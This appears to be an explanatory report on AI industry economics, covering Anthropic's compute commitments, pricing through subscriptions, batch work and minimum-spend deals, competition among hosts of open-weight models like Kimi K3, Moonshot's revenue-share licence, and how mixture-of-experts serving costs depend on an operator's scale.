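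Amodei described the problem to Patel with a larger example. A developer contracts for $100 billion of computing a year, and each dollar of computing it uses to serve customers brings in $3 of revenue. Computing that customers do not need goes to research. The table shows the results at different levels of demand, ignoring salaries and other costs.

| Revenue | Computing used for customers | Computing left for research | Profit |
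|---|---|---|---|
| $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | $110 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| $100 billion | $33 billion | $67 billion | 0 |
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | −$25 billion |

Amodei used the second row as his forecast. If revenue is one third lower than forecast, the profit disappears. The gross margin is 67 per cent in every row, so it does not show whether the developer has bought too much. The extra research has some value, but the developer would not have chosen to pay for so much of it. If demand is higher than expected, profit rises but research suffers, which may weaken the next model.

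Amodei thinks AI developers mostly make a profit when they underestimate demand and a loss when they overestimate it. He told Patel that a developer can go bankrupt if it buys compute for explosive growth and that growth comes just a year late. Anthropic therefore plans for low growth, near the tenth percentile of what it expects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

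Even so, the version of the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 2 November 2026 listed total commitments of about $895.4 billion, "substantially all of which is related to compute and infrastructure", as Rijo quotes it. Eight days later the company raised the figure to $900.9 billion. Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all of the rest due between 2031 and 2045.

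Anthropic owes much of this money even if it uses little cloud computing. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts the minimum payments to three cloud companies at $276.2 billion: $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. By contrast, many of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice. Kahn reports that in June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it earned in the second quarter alone.

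If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a year, it would total about $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, its computing commitments average $117 billion a year, or 1.7 times that revenue. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing to pay for computing it has already ordered, though by much less than it grew in 2026.

The total of $900 billion still overstates the danger. Anthropic pays the three cloud companies only as they deliver the capacity. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), $213.8 billion of the earlier total either depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance, or can be terminated. Only $4.3 billion of that falls in the first year, so it helps little at first. Either side can also end Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery,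 at 90 days' notice from early 2027. For some of its own sites, Anthropic secures the building and power early but waits to order chips until it knows what it needs.

Anthropic also raised about $79 billion by selling shares when it went public in November, based on figures in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026). With no revenue, that would cover more than one year of its commitments but less than two.

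OpenAI has committed even more relative to its size. At the end of 2025, its commitments to cloud companies totaled about $665 billion and ran only to 2030, although it will have paid some of that since then. The total is about 17 times its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about seven times for Anthropic's commitments up to 2030.

### Filling the capacity

Once a developer has paid for its chips, nearly all the revenue from an extra customer helps cover fixed costs. The developer can price its service in several ways to keep the chips in use and make its income more predictable.

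Minimum-spend contracts pass part of the developer's commitment on to customers. Kahn reports that Anthropic is moving large customers to multi-year deals that they can't cancel, with a fixed minimum payment in return for cheaper tokens. If a customer paying $5 per million tokens has a one in five chance of leaving, the developer can expect, on average, $4 for each million it hopes to sell. If it has already paid for the chips, it can offer a guaranteed price as low as $4 and be no worse off. If it could hand back the chips when the customer left, saving $1 per million tokens, it would be worse off at any guaranteed price below $4.20. A developer with large commitments therefore has more reason to give discounts to customers who agree to a minimum spend.

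Subscriptions make income steadier from day to day. If serving a million tokens costs $1, a subscriber who pays $20 a month costs more to serve than they pay only if they use more than 20 million tokens that month, and light users make up for heavy ones. Usage limits let the developer sell more subscriptions than its chips could support if everyone used the model heavily at once. Consumer subscriptions made up about 60 per cent of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026, according to 张. However, subscribers can cancel at the end of the month, so subscriptions give little protection to a developer with a ten-year contract for chips.

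Developers fill quiet hours with batch work, which they sell at a discount to customers who are willing to wait. Suppose the developer's chips could produce 40 trillion tokens a month, but its customers buy only 25 trillion because demand is low at night. If it sells another 10 trillion tokens of batch work at $3 per million, 40 per cent below its normal price, it earns an extra $30 million a month and recovers its $1 billion in less than eight months instead of ten.

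Some of those tokens will come from customers who would otherwise have paid the full $5. The developer loses $2 on every million tokens that move to the cheaper rate and gains $3 on every million of new work, so it gains overall as long as less than 60 per cent of the batch work would have sold at full price. It also gives up any research it would have run on the same chips at night, so batch work is worth most to a seller with no research to run.

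## How free weights change costs and prices

A developer recovers its development costs by charging more for tokens than they cost to serve, which is easiest when nobody else can sell the same model. If it publishes the weights, it still pays the full cost of development, but any host can sell the model's answers without contributing to that cost, unless the licence requires payment.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer founded in 2023, began selling Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, on 27 July. The download is 1.56 terabytes, and seven providers were selling K3 through OpenRouter the same day (Willison, 2026). K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about 50 billion of them active for each token, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*.

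### What a host still pays for

Chips are the largest cost. K3's weights alone would fill 20 H100s with 80 GB of memory each. A host that rents whole nodes needs three eight-chip nodes, which leaves about 360 GB for the KV cache. At November's median rent of $3.92 per chip-hour, the 24 chips cost $94 an hour, or about $68,000 a month, even if nobody sends a request. A host that owns its chips pays for the hardware, electricity and cooling.

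The chips in the three nodes have to exchange data for every token, so the host also needs very fast connections between them. It needs engineers too. Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* lists their work as splitting the model across chips, running the inference software, managing memory, adding servers as demand grows and keeping the service stable. Before the American cloud company DigitalOcean could offer K3, it had to choose hardware, tune its software and check the results against Moonshot's benchmarks. A host also pays for customer support and card processing, and its token sales have to cover the rent for idle hours.

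Some sellers of K3 avoid most of these costs by forwarding each request to a company that runs the model. These resellers keep the difference between the wholesale and retail prices.

### Why competition should push prices down

Suppose two hosts serve the same open-weight model, each renting a server for $30 an hour that can produce 20 million tokens an hour. Customers want 20 million tokens an hour in total and buy from the cheaper host. If both charge $5 per million tokens, they split the business and each makes $20 an hour after rent. If one cuts its price to $4.90, it wins all the customers, fills its server and makes $68 an hour. The other loses the $30 an hour it pays in rent, so it cuts its price to $4.80.

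Each price cut makes sense for the host offering it, because an extra token costs almost nothing to serve on a server with spare capacity. But at $1.50 even a full server only just covers its rent, and if the hosts split the business, each loses $15 an hour. Eventually one gives up its server. The other can then raise its price, but not far above $1.50, or a new host will rent a server and undercut it.

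Economists call this Bertrand competition. While hosts have spare capacity, the price can fall towards marginal cost, which is too low to cover the rent. In the long run, it should settle near the average cost of a well-filled server. Neither price leaves much to pay for development. At $1.50 per million tokens, the imaginary developer that spent $1 billion on its model and spends $1 per million tokens to serve it would earn only 50 cents per million. It would have to sell 2,000 trillion tokens to recover the $1 billion, eight times as many as at $5.

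### What hosts charge for Kimi K3

Moonshot itself charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. Cached input, which is text the server has recently read and still has in its KV cache, is 30 cents per million tokens. Cached input is common with AI agents because they resend the growing conversation at every step.

The next table compares five hosts. Artificial Analysis lists the same average price for Moonshot, Baseten and Databricks, $2.31 per million tokens. Moonshot's three rates average exactly that if 70 per cent of the tokens are cached input, 20 per cent new input and 10 per cent output. The other price comparisons come from Wallstreetcn, and the remaining columns from Artificial Analysis.

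| Host | Price compared with Moonshot's | Tokens per second | Longest context, in tokens | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseten | The same | 96 | 1.05 million | 99% |
| Databricks | The same | 112 | 205,000 | 93% |
| Modal | About the same | 155 | 1.05 million | 98% |
| Together AI | About the same | 55 | 1.05 million | 100% |
| DigitalOcean | Slightly lower | 48 | 1.05 million | – |

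The hosts differ more in speed than in price. Modal is nearly three times as fast as Together AI, and Databricks accepts only a fifth as much text. The accuracy score seems to compare each host's version with a reference version, since Parasail scored 102 per cent. Gaps of a point or two therefore mean little, but Databricks also scored lower than Baseten in Artificial Analysis' October comparison, with 95 per cent against 98.

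Hosts can also differ in numerical precision, the number of bits they use for each weight. Moonshot released K3 in the MXFP4 format, which uses about four bits per weight, so a host has little room to save memory by rounding further. Doubleword's *Kimi K3* lists that format for its service, but many hosts do not state what they use. Each host also chooses its own inference software and caching (Wang, 2026). In Wang's test, answers began after a median of 1.4 seconds through the host Fireworks and 3.2 seconds through Moonshot, with no clear difference in quality.

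A wider sample shows more price competition. In late November, OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page for K3 listed 28 offers from 19 hosts, some of which sell the model at more than one speed. The average price in this table uses the same mix of tokens as before.

| Offer | New input | Cached input | Output | Average price | Tokens per second | Share of K3 tokens sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average price | $0.28 | $0.13 | $9.60 | $1.11 | 111 | 14.4% |
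| Second lowest | $0.18 | $0.18 | $11.01 | $1.26 | 91 | 6.2% |
| Lowest output price | $1.85 | $0.19 | $9.50 | $1.45 | 22 | 0.3% |
| Lowest new-input price | $0.15 | $0.15 | $16.00 | $1.74 | 92 | 9.8% |
| Ten offers at Moonshot's price | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $2.31 | 36–150 | 34.1% |
| Three most expensive | $4.50 | $0.45 | $22.50 | $3.47 | 61–74 | 1.6% |

The cheapest offer costs less than half of Moonshot's price, is faster than most offers at Moonshot's price, and has the largest share of sales. The nine offers that charge 45 cents or less for new input account for 59 per cent of tokens. Some of these hosts adjust their prices often. Between OpenRouter's lists of 21 and 25 November, the output price of two offers apparently fell from $15.75 to $15, while the number of offers at exactly $3 for input and $15 for output stayed at ten.

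Customers can pay different amounts at hosts with the same list price. Across those ten offers, they paid average prices from $0.45 to $2.22 per million input tokens, because the share of input that came from the cache ranged from 95 to 29 per cent.

Most of these prices still seem well above the cost of the chips. Epoch AI's inference paper put the cost of DeepSeek-V3 at $1.10 per million output tokens with chips at $2 an hour. K3 has about 1.4 times as many active parameters, and its weights need about 2.3 times as much memory. If cost rises in proportion, K3 costs $1.50 to $2.50 per million tokens at the same chip price, or $3 to $5 at November's median rent. If the chips were idle half the time, that would double to between $6 and $10. The lowest output prices are near the top of this range, but $15 is well above it. However, the estimate assumes short contexts, and long ones cost much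 more.

DeepSeek's prices support the same conclusion. Its V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, about as many as K3, and Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026) lists its output price as $1.98 per million tokens off-peak and $3.96 at peak times. K3's price of $15 is about four to eight times as high. DeepSeek may be willing to accept very little profit, but the doubling at peak times matches the theory's prediction for a seller that sometimes runs out of spare capacity.

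Wallstreetcn finds it suspicious that so many hosts charge Moonshot's price for K3, since their costs must differ, but it reports no evidence that Moonshot requires them to match it. Some hosts also matched Moonshot's price for an older model, Kimi K2.6, before Moonshot began requiring hosts to make deals with it. Token Monopoly's *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers* compared 22 sellers on the same monthly workload. Moonshot and seven hosts charged $263, eleven hosts charged less, down to $204, and three charged more. The hosts probably used Moonshot's price as a convenient starting point, and those selling K3 may be doing the same. Many customers may also prefer to buy from a company they already trust or have a contract with, even if another host is cheaper.

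### Concentration among developers and hosts

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a study of competition between developers, divides the cost of a model into a large fixed cost for pre-training, a smaller fixed cost for adapting it to each field, and a low variable cost for running it. This cost structure creates economies of scale. Developers also benefit from economies of scope, because one model can serve many industries, which all help pay for the same pre-training. Korinek and Vipra conclude that the market may become more concentrated over time. They also worry that developers will combine with their suppliers of chips and data, or with companies that sell products based on their models.

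When Korinek and Vipra wrote, however, the market was becoming less concentrated. In September 2023 GPT-4 had a clear lead, but by November 2024 sixteen developers had models that scored higher than the original GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra cite observers who thought that the leading developers' prices barely covered variable costs, and they describe the market as close to Bertrand competition. This is consistent with their warning, because if competition leaves no money for development, some developers will drop out until the rest can charge more. Anthropic's gross margin of 85 per cent in the first half of 2026 suggests that at least one leading developer no longer prices near variable cost.

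Hosting could have a different structure because extra volume stops mattering at a much lower level, about a trillion tokens in the earlier example. Many hosts can reach that volume in the same market. K3's largest offer on OpenRouter has 14 per cent of the tokens. By contrast, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold access to the same models, received 69 per cent of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, according to Korinek and Vipra. OpenRouter's figures probably understate how concentrated hosting is, because OpenRouter spreads requests among hosts automatically and its figures leave out customers who buy directly.

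Large hosts still have some advantages, such as cheaper chips and steadier demand. All hosts depend on a concentrated chip market. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs in early 2024.

### Why developers give their weights away

Publicity is one reason companies publish their models' weights. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* recounts that Moonshot kept its first model closed, and the model attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. Programmers then found those models cheap and effective, and K3 reached the front page of the *New York Times*.

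Moonshot also had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted K3. According to The Standard, demand rose so fast in the first 48 hours that the company stopped accepting new subscribers. Other hosts can serve the customers Moonshot turns away, and those who don't want to send confidential data to a Chinese company.

Meta had different reasons for publishing its Llama models. Korinek and Vipra point out that Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving a model away did not reduce its main income. Its first Llama was also well behind the frontier, and they argue that Meta could attract attention only by making the model free.

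Some observers suspect Chinese developers of trying to make AI models so cheap that American developers cannot profit from them. Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* lists this among the theories that circulated after K3's launch. Another was that Chinese developers have no grand plan and just want users and prestige. Moonshot's behaviour fits the second theory better, because it asks hosts for a share of their revenue, which a company trying to drive prices to zero would not do.

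Open models may still have lowered prices for closed ones. Solvimon, which sells billing software, notes that after K3's launch Anthropic cancelled a planned price increase for one model, and OpenAI priced a new model 60 per cent below its predecessor's launch price. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with each other, so K3 may have had little effect on either decision.

### How developers earn money from open models

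Most developers of open models also sell access to them. Moonshot sells subscriptions for $19 to $199 a month, and it was the only seller of K3 for the first 11 days. It was also the only seller at first of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release of the weights on 5 November. A head start of less than two weeks helps with publicity, but sales in that time cannot pay for much development.

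Other businesses or investors can cover the rest. Alibaba has a large cloud business and has tried offering the most advanced version of Qwen only there, according to Interconnected. DeepSeek belongs to a hedge fund, and Alibaba and Tencent have both invested in Moonshot. State support is less direct. Korinek and Vipra describe a $47.5 billion Chinese fund for the domestic chip industry, which may eventually give developers more chips to buy.

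Moonshot's licences now give it another source of income. The July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 only required companies whose products had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to "prominently display" the model's name. The K3 licence keeps a similar rule and adds a stricter one for any company that sells "Model as a Service", a category that covers most hosts. If the company and its affiliates have revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, it "must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before it uses K3 commercially.

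The limit applies to a company's total revenue, so a large cloud company cannot stay below it by selling only a little K3. Interconnected calls the limit "comically low". The rule does not apply to companies that use K3 internally, build it into a specific feature of a product, or only relay requests to another host. Other developers' licences have been more generous. Meta's licence for Llama excluded only companies with 700 million or more monthly users, mainly to keep out rival social networks. In July 2025, according to Willison, Alibaba and Z.ai used standard open-source licences, which do not require hosts to pay.

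The K3 licence does not set a fee. In August, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 per cent of their revenue from K3, according to a Reuters report relayed in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). Wallstreetcn adds that some smaller cloud companies had already signed similar deals, but that the three large ones had not settled which revenue would count or how Moonshot could check the number of tokens sold. Artificial Analysis listed Amazon among K3's hosts by late October, so Amazon and Moonshot have presumably reached some agreement. Microsoft's customers could already use K3 through Fireworks in July, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026).

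A revenue share raises the lowest price at which a host can cover its costs. If a million tokens cost c to serve and the developer takes a share s of the revenue, the host breaks even at

price = c ÷ (1 − s)

If a large host spends $7 to serve K3 and owes Moonshot 30 per cent of its revenue, it must charge at least $10 to cover both. All large hosts owe this share, so competition between them cannot remove it from the price. A small host is exempt, so with the same $7 cost it can charge $10 and keep the $3 difference. It loses this advantage if it grows past the exemption limit. A host that earns $21 million a year, all of it from K3, could owe Moonshot $6.3 million.

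At K3's list price, Moonshot would receive $4.50 for every million output tokens a host sells, without needing chips to serve them. But it would take a lot of sales to pay for development. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year. To cover that with a 30 per cent share, a developer would need its hosts to sell $470 million of tokens a year, or about 200 trillion tokens at K3's average price of $2.31 per million.

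### Whether strong open models will keep coming

In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones. K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability in July, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in October K3.1 Pro scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But such scores don't account for how many tokens a model needs. According to Solvimon, K3 used so many at its launch that comparable tasks cost 50 to 70 per cent more than with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, despite similar token prices.

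A developer cannot take back weights that others have already downloaded, but hosts will need newer models as customers move on, and the developers' finances give reason to doubt that they will keep releasing them for free. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent over $300 million in less than a year. Moonshot now sells its best model, K3.1 Pro, for a third less than it charged for K3 in July. At $2 for input and $10 for output, K3.1 Pro costs the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, so Moonshot no longer has much room to charge more for a better model. Moonshot is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and new investors will probably want it to earn more from its models.

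Moonshot's shortage of chips gives it a reason to keep publishing weights, so that other companies can serve the model. The shortage also leaves Moonshot with fewer chips for developing the next model.

American law could also restrict supply. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who doubts that courts would let the government ban the use of weights that a company has simply downloaded. The government could more easily stop a contract that pays Moonshot, by blocking the transaction or putting Moonshot on a sanctions list. Large American hosts might then lose K3. A small host without a contract would be in a stronger legal position, though its customers might be nervous about using the model.

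One developer's withdrawal would not end the supply of open-weight models. Xiaomi and DeepSeek also publish strong models, and the French company Mistral sells its open-weight Mistral Large 4 for $2.10 per million output tokens. Developers seem more likely to tighten their terms gradually, by keeping their best models private for longer or requiring more hosts to pay for them. Moonshot currently exempts small hosts from its charges, but it could lower the limit for that exemption in the licence for any new model.

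## How serving cost depends on the size of the operator

The largest open-weight models often cost a small host several times as much per token to serve as they cost a large one, because nearly all of them are mixtures of experts, which need a very large number of simultaneous users before they become cheap to serve. A small host of Kimi K3 does not owe Moonshot the share of revenue, up to 30 per cent, that the company has asked of the largest hosts, but that saving is worth little if each token costs several times as much to generate.

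### Why a mixture of experts needs more users

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has the same design as DeepSeek-V3, with 61 layers. In 58 of them, the router selects 8 of 256 experts, and every token also uses one shared expert. Mazurek and Schreiber (2025), in *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model*, stress that the router makes a new selection for every token at every layer, rather than once per conversation. An answer of a few hundred tokens therefore uses most of the model, so the host has to keep all 671 billion weights in memory.

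The design saves arithmetic, but it weakens batching, in which many users share one read of the weights. If b users each receive one token per step, and the router sends each token to k of E experts, then

tokens per expert = b × k ÷ E

For R1 this is b × 8 ÷ 256, or b ÷ 32. With 32 users, the average expert therefore receives one token, whereas in a dense model all 32 users would share each read of the weights. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) calls this factor of 32 the "MoE tax". The next table shows its effect in one layer of R1, assuming the router uses all experts equally often.

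| Users in the batch | Experts the chips must read, out of 256 | Tokens sharing each read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 16 | 102 | 1.3 |
| 64 | 222 | 2.3 |
| 256 | 256 | 8 |
| 1,024 | 256 | 32 |

The first few dozen users share few experts. Going from 1 user to 16 makes the chips read nearly 13 times as many experts. The cost per token falls mainly because the users share the attention weights and the shared expert. Yuan and Long estimate that R1 with 4-bit weights reads 18.5 GB per token for one user. Adding a second user lowers that to about 14.5 GB, whereas it would halve the figure for a dense model.

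Keeping an H100's arithmetic units fully busy with a dense model takes about 280 users with 8-bit weights, as calculated earlier, or about half that with 4-bit weights. Yuan and Long use 148, which they multiply by 32 for R1 to get about 4,700 users. A node doesn't have enough memory for that many. Their limit for one node, 2,200 conversations of 32,000 tokens, is also much too high. DeepSeek's cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, according to Mazurek and Schreiber, so each of those conversations would fill 2.2 GB. Eight H100s have about 240 GB free after loading the 4-bit weights, enough for just over a hundred such conversations, or about 1,700 users at 2,000 tokens each.

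The factor depends on the model. Counting the shared expert lowers R1's factor to about 29, by the formula in Finn's *The economics of speculative decoding*. Kimi K2.6 uses 8 of 384 experts, according to the coding-software company Cline, so its factor is 48. The factor applies to the number of users, not the cost. A host can serve R1 at a reasonable cost long before it has 4,700 users, but it needs far more users than it would for a dense model with the same number of active weights.

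### Spreading the experts over many chips

Large operators solve the problem with expert parallelism. Each chip holds only a few of each layer's experts, a copy of the attention weights, and the caches of its own users. At each layer, it sends every token's intermediate result to the chips that hold the chosen experts, and they send back their output. Each expert then receives tokens from users across the cluster, and its chip can process them together after reading the expert's weights once.

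*InferenceX v2*, a SemiAnalysis benchmark report (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), illustrates the saving with 32 chips. If the chips work as one group, they read a single copy of R1 at each step, about 21 GB per chip. If they work as four separate groups of eight, each group has to read its own copy, about 84 GB per chip.

A larger group of chips also leaves more memory on each chip for users' caches. With 8-bit weights, R1's experts take up about 661 GB, split across the group, and every chip also has to hold the 10 GB of attention weights. The weights take up about 51 GB of each H100's 80 GB in a group of 16 chips, and about 19 GB in a group of 72. Each chip in the larger group can therefore hold many more caches, and the additional users send still more tokens to each expert.

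The drawback is the traffic between chips. Mazurek and Schreiber put it at about nine times that of the traditional method, in which every chip holds a slice of every expert. A chip in an ordinary node can send 900 GB a second to the other chips in that node, but only 50 to 100 GB a second to chips in other nodes. Engineers hide much of the delay by splitting the batch in two, so that the chips process one half while data for the other is in transit. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 avoids the slow links by joining 72 chips in one rack with fast connections. The traditional method can still be the better choice on only one or two nodes.

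Some experts are also used more than others, and every chip in the group has to wait for the one with the most work. DeepSeek's software copies the most used experts onto several chips. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by the team behind the free serving software SGLang, describes adding 32 copies to the 256 experts, which puts four on each of 72 chips. The imbalance gets worse as the group grows, and the team was still working on it a year later, according to LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026).

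### An estimate of an eightyfold gap

Yuan and Long compare the cost of generating R1's output on one node and on a cluster. They assume that a node of eight H100s costs $350,000, lasts two years and runs continuously. The hardware therefore costs $20 an hour, and 5 kilowatts of power at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour adds another dollar.

| | One node, 16 users | One node, 100 users | Cluster of 96 chips |
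|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second for each user | 17 | 6 | – |
| Output tokens per second in total | 270 | 620 | 268,000 |
| Cost per hour | $21 | $21 | $252 |
| Cost per million output tokens | $21 | $9.41 | $0.26 |

The comparison excludes the cheaper of the two node figures because 6 tokens a second is slower than people read. That leaves $21 against $0.26, a difference of about 80 times.

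Yuan and Long argue for a rival product, the Skymizer HTX-301, a chip with little computing power and a lot of cheap, slow memory. They thank Skymizer's chief executive and a product manager for help with the chip's configurations and component prices. They estimate that the HTX-301 generates R1's output for about $12 per million tokens, which is attractive only if the alternative is a node at $21.

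The figure for the node comes from a single benchmark on GitHub, which used 4-bit weights and the free serving software vLLM. The hardware should do much better. Each step for 16 users requires reading about 40 per cent of the experts, or 132 GB at four bits per weight, plus about 8 GB of shared weights. At the memory speed assumed earlier, eight H100s can do that in 7 milliseconds. Exchanges between the chips add about 3 milliseconds, if each takes 11 microseconds and each of the 61 layers needs four. Every user would then get about 100 tokens a second instead of 17, at a cost of about $3.60 per million tokens. Real software will not quite reach that speed, but a sixfold shortfall suggests that the benchmarked system was poorly tuned. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* reports up to 500 tokens a second per user for GLM-5, a 744-billion-weight model, on a newer B200 server with software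 written for speed.

The eightyfold gap is between a weak result for the node and the SGLang team's best result for the cluster.

### DeepSeek's own figures and the SGLang test

DeepSeek published statistics for one day of its service in early 2025. According to DeepSeek AI Insights' unofficial copy, *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), the service used an average of 226.75 nodes, which cost $87,072 a day at $2 per chip-hour. The Decoder reported that the models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens in those 24 hours. Dividing the total cost by the output tokens alone gives 52 cents per million.

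That is twice Yuan and Long's figure for a cluster, even though DeepSeek assumed cheaper chips. But it covers a real service, including the nodes that process prompts and the quieter hours of the day. It therefore confirms that a large operator can serve R1 for well under a dollar per million output tokens. The disclosure became famous for a theoretical profit of 545 per cent of cost, which assumed that DeepSeek charged R1's full price for every token. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) explains that real revenue was lower because the website and app were free, V3 was cheaper than R1, and DeepSeek gave discounts at night.

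The SGLang team then tried to match DeepSeek's performance on 12 rented nodes, each with eight H100s. Its decode test used nine nodes and produced 22,282 output tokens a second per node, or about 2,800 per chip, with 2,000-token prompts. At $2 per chip-hour, that is 20 cents per million output tokens. In a separate test with longer prompts, the team came within 6.6 per cent of DeepSeek's published performance profile. The result doesn't seem to depend on one team's software, since vLLM's developers have reported a similar 2,200 tokens a second per chip on H200s.

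The team also ran the model on pairs of nodes without large-scale expert parallelism. R1's 8-bit weights do not fit on one node of H100s, so a pair is the smallest possible group. The large group produced 5.2 times as many tokens per node as the pairs. With this ratio, we can break the eightyfold gap into parts.

| Setup | Output tokens per second per node | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
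| Yuan and Long's node, 16 users | 270 | – |
| The same node, 100 users | 620 | 2.3 times |
| SGLang on pairs of nodes, heavily loaded | 4,300 | 6.9 times |
| SGLang on a large group | 22,300 | 5.2 times |

Only the last step measures what a small operator loses by having too few chips. The first is due entirely to having more users. The middle one is due partly to better software, partly to more users, and partly to a test in which other machines processed the prompts. A small host can download the same software, so it can make up much of that middle difference if it finds enough customers.

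The SGLang tests overstate how well both setups would perform in normal use, because each always had as much work as it could handle. The team also arranged the experts to suit the test data, which especially helps the larger setup. To stay that busy at 20 tokens a second per user, nine nodes would need about 10,000 people waiting for an answer at once, and two nodes would need about 430.

### What current benchmarks show

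SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a public benchmark that it repeats as chips and software change. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues compared the chips in a GB200 rack with the B200, a similar chip in an ordinary eight-chip node. When each user received 60 tokens a second, each chip in the rack generated nearly three times as many R1 tokens as a B200. At 130 tokens a second, the rack had almost no advantage and cost more per token. Faster service requires smaller batches, which leave little work to divide among a large group of chips.

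Results for the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro follow the same pattern. The costs in this table come from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T — B200 vs GB200 NVL72 Performance per Dollar*. They are very low because the test replays the work of coding agents, in which most tokens are input that the server has already cached.

| Tokens per second for each user | B200, cost per million tokens | GB200 rack, cost per million tokens |
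|---|---|---|
| 75 | $0.061 | $0.043 |
| 110 | $0.083 | $0.136 |
| 145 | $0.158 | $0.192 |

Even at lower speeds, the rack is not always cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*, another set of results for the same model and type of work, reports that the newer GB300 rack cost 54 per cent more per token than B200s at 50 tokens a second. Agents' long conversations fill the memory with caches that users cannot share, which probably reduces the gain from pooling the experts. SemiAnalysis also warns that it calculates costs differently for setups that use separate chips for prompts and answers, so small differences mean little.

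Large groups of chips do better with fixed prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) found in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that a GB200 rack performed up to five times as well as B200s at low speeds when V4 Pro came out. By June, a GB300 rack could generate V4 Pro's output for 15.6 cents per million tokens at 50 tokens a second per user. They attribute the rack's performance mainly to spreading the experts over more chips.

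Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* gives the highest recent estimate. Using InferenceX data from December 2025, it finds that a rack can serve fast reasoning at one-fifteenth of the alternatives' cost per token. Later results at high speeds suggest the opposite. Software for eight-chip nodes has since improved a great deal, so the fifteenfold gap is probably out of date.

A fair estimate is that a node with plenty of customers and good software costs 1.5 to 5 times as much per token as a cluster at ordinary speeds, and about the same for fast service or long agent sessions. With only 16 users, the gap is much larger. Even the ideal $3.60 is 14 times the cluster's 26 cents, and Yuan and Long's $21 is 80 times as much.

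At market prices, a host can make a profit without a 96-chip cluster, but it needs hundreds of simultaneous users. Patel and colleagues estimated that Crusoe, a cloud company that sold R1 for $5.40 per million output tokens, spent at most $2.96 to generate them, before allowing for idle time. At Crusoe's price, a host with Yuan and Long's node would lose almost $16 per million tokens. The pairs of nodes in the SGLang test generate a million tokens for about $1.40 if each node costs $21 an hour, so a host using them could make a profit at that price even if they were busy only a third of the time.

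### Models that fit on one or two chips

Large operators lose most of their technical advantage with smaller models. A model with 30 billion weights fits on one chip, and a few dozen users are enough to make it cheap to serve. An operator with a million users mostly runs more copies of the same setup, which doesn't make each copy more efficient.

*Beyond Benchmarks* reports Winning Health's tests on two A800 chips, which show how little hardware this takes. For four more of the tested models, the table gives the cheapest setting that met the company's minimum of 20 tokens a second. These figures assign the entire hardware cost to output.

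| Model | Weights | Simultaneous users | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 64 | $0.27 |
| Mistral-Small | 24 billion | 64 | $0.30 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | 64 | $0.34 |
| WiNGPT-3.5 | 30 billion | 48 | $0.43 |

Having too few users still raises the cost, but less sharply. Serving gpt-oss-20b to 8 users costs 86 cents per million output tokens, about three times as much as serving it to 64.

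The low cost also lets competitors charge little. Epoch AI found that in 2024 the prices of Llama 3 8B and 70B were less than twice the cost of renting the chips, so a small host paying the same rent would have had to keep its chips busy more than half the time to break even.

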